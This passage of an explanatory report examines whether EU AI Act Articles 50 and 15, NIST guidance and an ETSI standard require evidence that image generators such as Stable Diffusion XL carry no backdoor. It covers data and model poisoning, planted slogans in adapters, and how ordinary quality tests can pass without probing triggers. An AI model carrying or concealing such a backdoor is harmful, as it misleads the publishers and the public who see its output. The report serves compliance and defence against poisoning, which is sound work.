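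The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems have until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that this applies to American companies whose output reaches users in the EU.

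The publisher didn't train Stable Diffusion XL, but it may still have to mark its pictures because it has added an adapter. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, a company that changes a system it runs can count as a provider under the Act.

Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), companies that sign the code agree to use more than one layer of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Content credentials are an obvious choice for the metadata.

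The festival picture satisfies the marking rule because its mark identifies it as generated. Regulators therefore have no grounds under Article 50 to object to the slogan, although the publisher could face a fine for releasing an otherwise acceptable picture without a mark.

### Poisoning and high-risk systems

Article 15 deals with backdoors more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components). A backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint or text encoder would be a clear example of model poisoning.

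But the rule doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That date covers listed sensitive uses, including biometric identification, employment, credit and education. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

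Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, so the same copy of Stable Diffusion could be high-risk in one organisation and not in another. Most image generators will fall outside the category. The list of high-risk uses does not include illustrating novels, newspaper columns or advertisements, although a planted logo or political slant is most likely to reach the public through these uses.

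Using a generator in a listed field isn't enough for it to be covered either. The education entries concern decisions about students, such as admissions and marking, so a generator that draws teaching slides probably isn't covered. A generator that illustrates a job advertisement is probably also not covered, unless the system also helps to choose the applicants.

A generator inside a medical device is more likely to count as high-risk. A diffusion model that filled in missing parts of a scanner's images would probably be covered if the scanner needed outside approval before sale. A separate generator that produced practice X-rays for students probably would not be.

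Generated images used as training data are the most awkward case. Suppose a company trains face-recognition software on generated faces. The software may be high-risk, in which case the company would have to take suitable measures against poisoned training data, including images from a backdoored generator. But the generator's developer might have no duty under Article 15, since generating faces isn't a listed use. The company would then have to ask the developer for evidence, and the developer would have no matching legal obligation to provide it.

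### Guidance from NIST

The taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) covers backdoor poisoning and model poisoning and classifies backdoors as integrity violations, but it doesn't set requirements.

NIST's more practical advice is still unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies its general security framework to AI. The profile came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST's (2026) slides for a working session in May still linked to that draft. According to Farmer and Abutouq, who summarised it for a law firm, organisations should include data poisoning in their risk assessments.

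Under the agency's 2023 risk management framework, organisations should manage the risks of third-party software and data, and keep monitoring any pre-trained models they use. These recommendations would cover both the publisher's checkpoint and its contractor. The framework is voluntary, though a customer or government agency could require it in a contract.

### The European baseline standard

A more specific standard from ETSI, a European standards body, covers generative AI and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

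Developers must publish hashes for the model components they release. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. The publisher would have to do this for an adapter from an anonymous creator on Civitai. Operators must also repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use, rather than rely on the developer's results.

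ETSI acknowledges that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires developers who use public data to record where the data came from and how they obtained it. The records should include each page's address and the date of collection. If researchers later reported poisoned pictures, a developer could use these records to check whether it had trained its model on them.

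Several of the standard's recommendations would help against backdoors after deployment. These include using independent security testers, analysing logs for unexpected behaviour, and keeping a known good version of the system that can be restored. Another is to monitor the model's internal states where this could reveal a threat, as detectors such as NDDL do. But the standard doesn't mention backdoors by name. An operator could satisfy the requirement to re-run evaluations by repeating an ordinary image-quality test, and could get excellent results without trying any likely triggers.

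The standard's "shall" requirements bind only organisations that have agreed to follow it or must follow it for another reason. European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally, but adoption doesn't make it law. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

### Does any rule require evidence that there is no backdoor?

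None of these rules does. They ask for related things:

| Rule | Model origin | Poisoning | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing about where the model came from | Nothing | Yes, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against tampering with pre-trained components | Measures to prevent, detect and respond, where appropriate | Only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
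| NIST guidance | Manage third-party risks and monitor pre-trained models | Include it in risk assessments | No |
| ETSI standard | Hashes, written justification and repeated evaluations | Records of public training data; threat models should include it | Only if a contract or another rule requires it |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a guarantee. Once it applies, the provider of a high-risk generator will need to show that it has taken suitable measures against poisoning. The provider could do this with signed files, training records and tests, but the generator might still contain a backdoor that all of them missed.

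Nobody can yet prove that an open-ended generator has no trigger, so a law requiring that proof would amount to a ban. Lawmakers could instead require specific evidence, such as tests on a stated number of prompts by someone independent of the developer, but none of these four rules sets a minimum for such evidence.

Without waiting for a law, the publisher can write the parts of ETSI's standard that it needs into its contract with the adapter's supplier, including the hashes, the list of training pictures and a duty to report any poisoning discovered later. The standard doesn't include a right to test the adapter for backdoors and to refuse it if the slogan appears, but the publisher can add that to the contract too.
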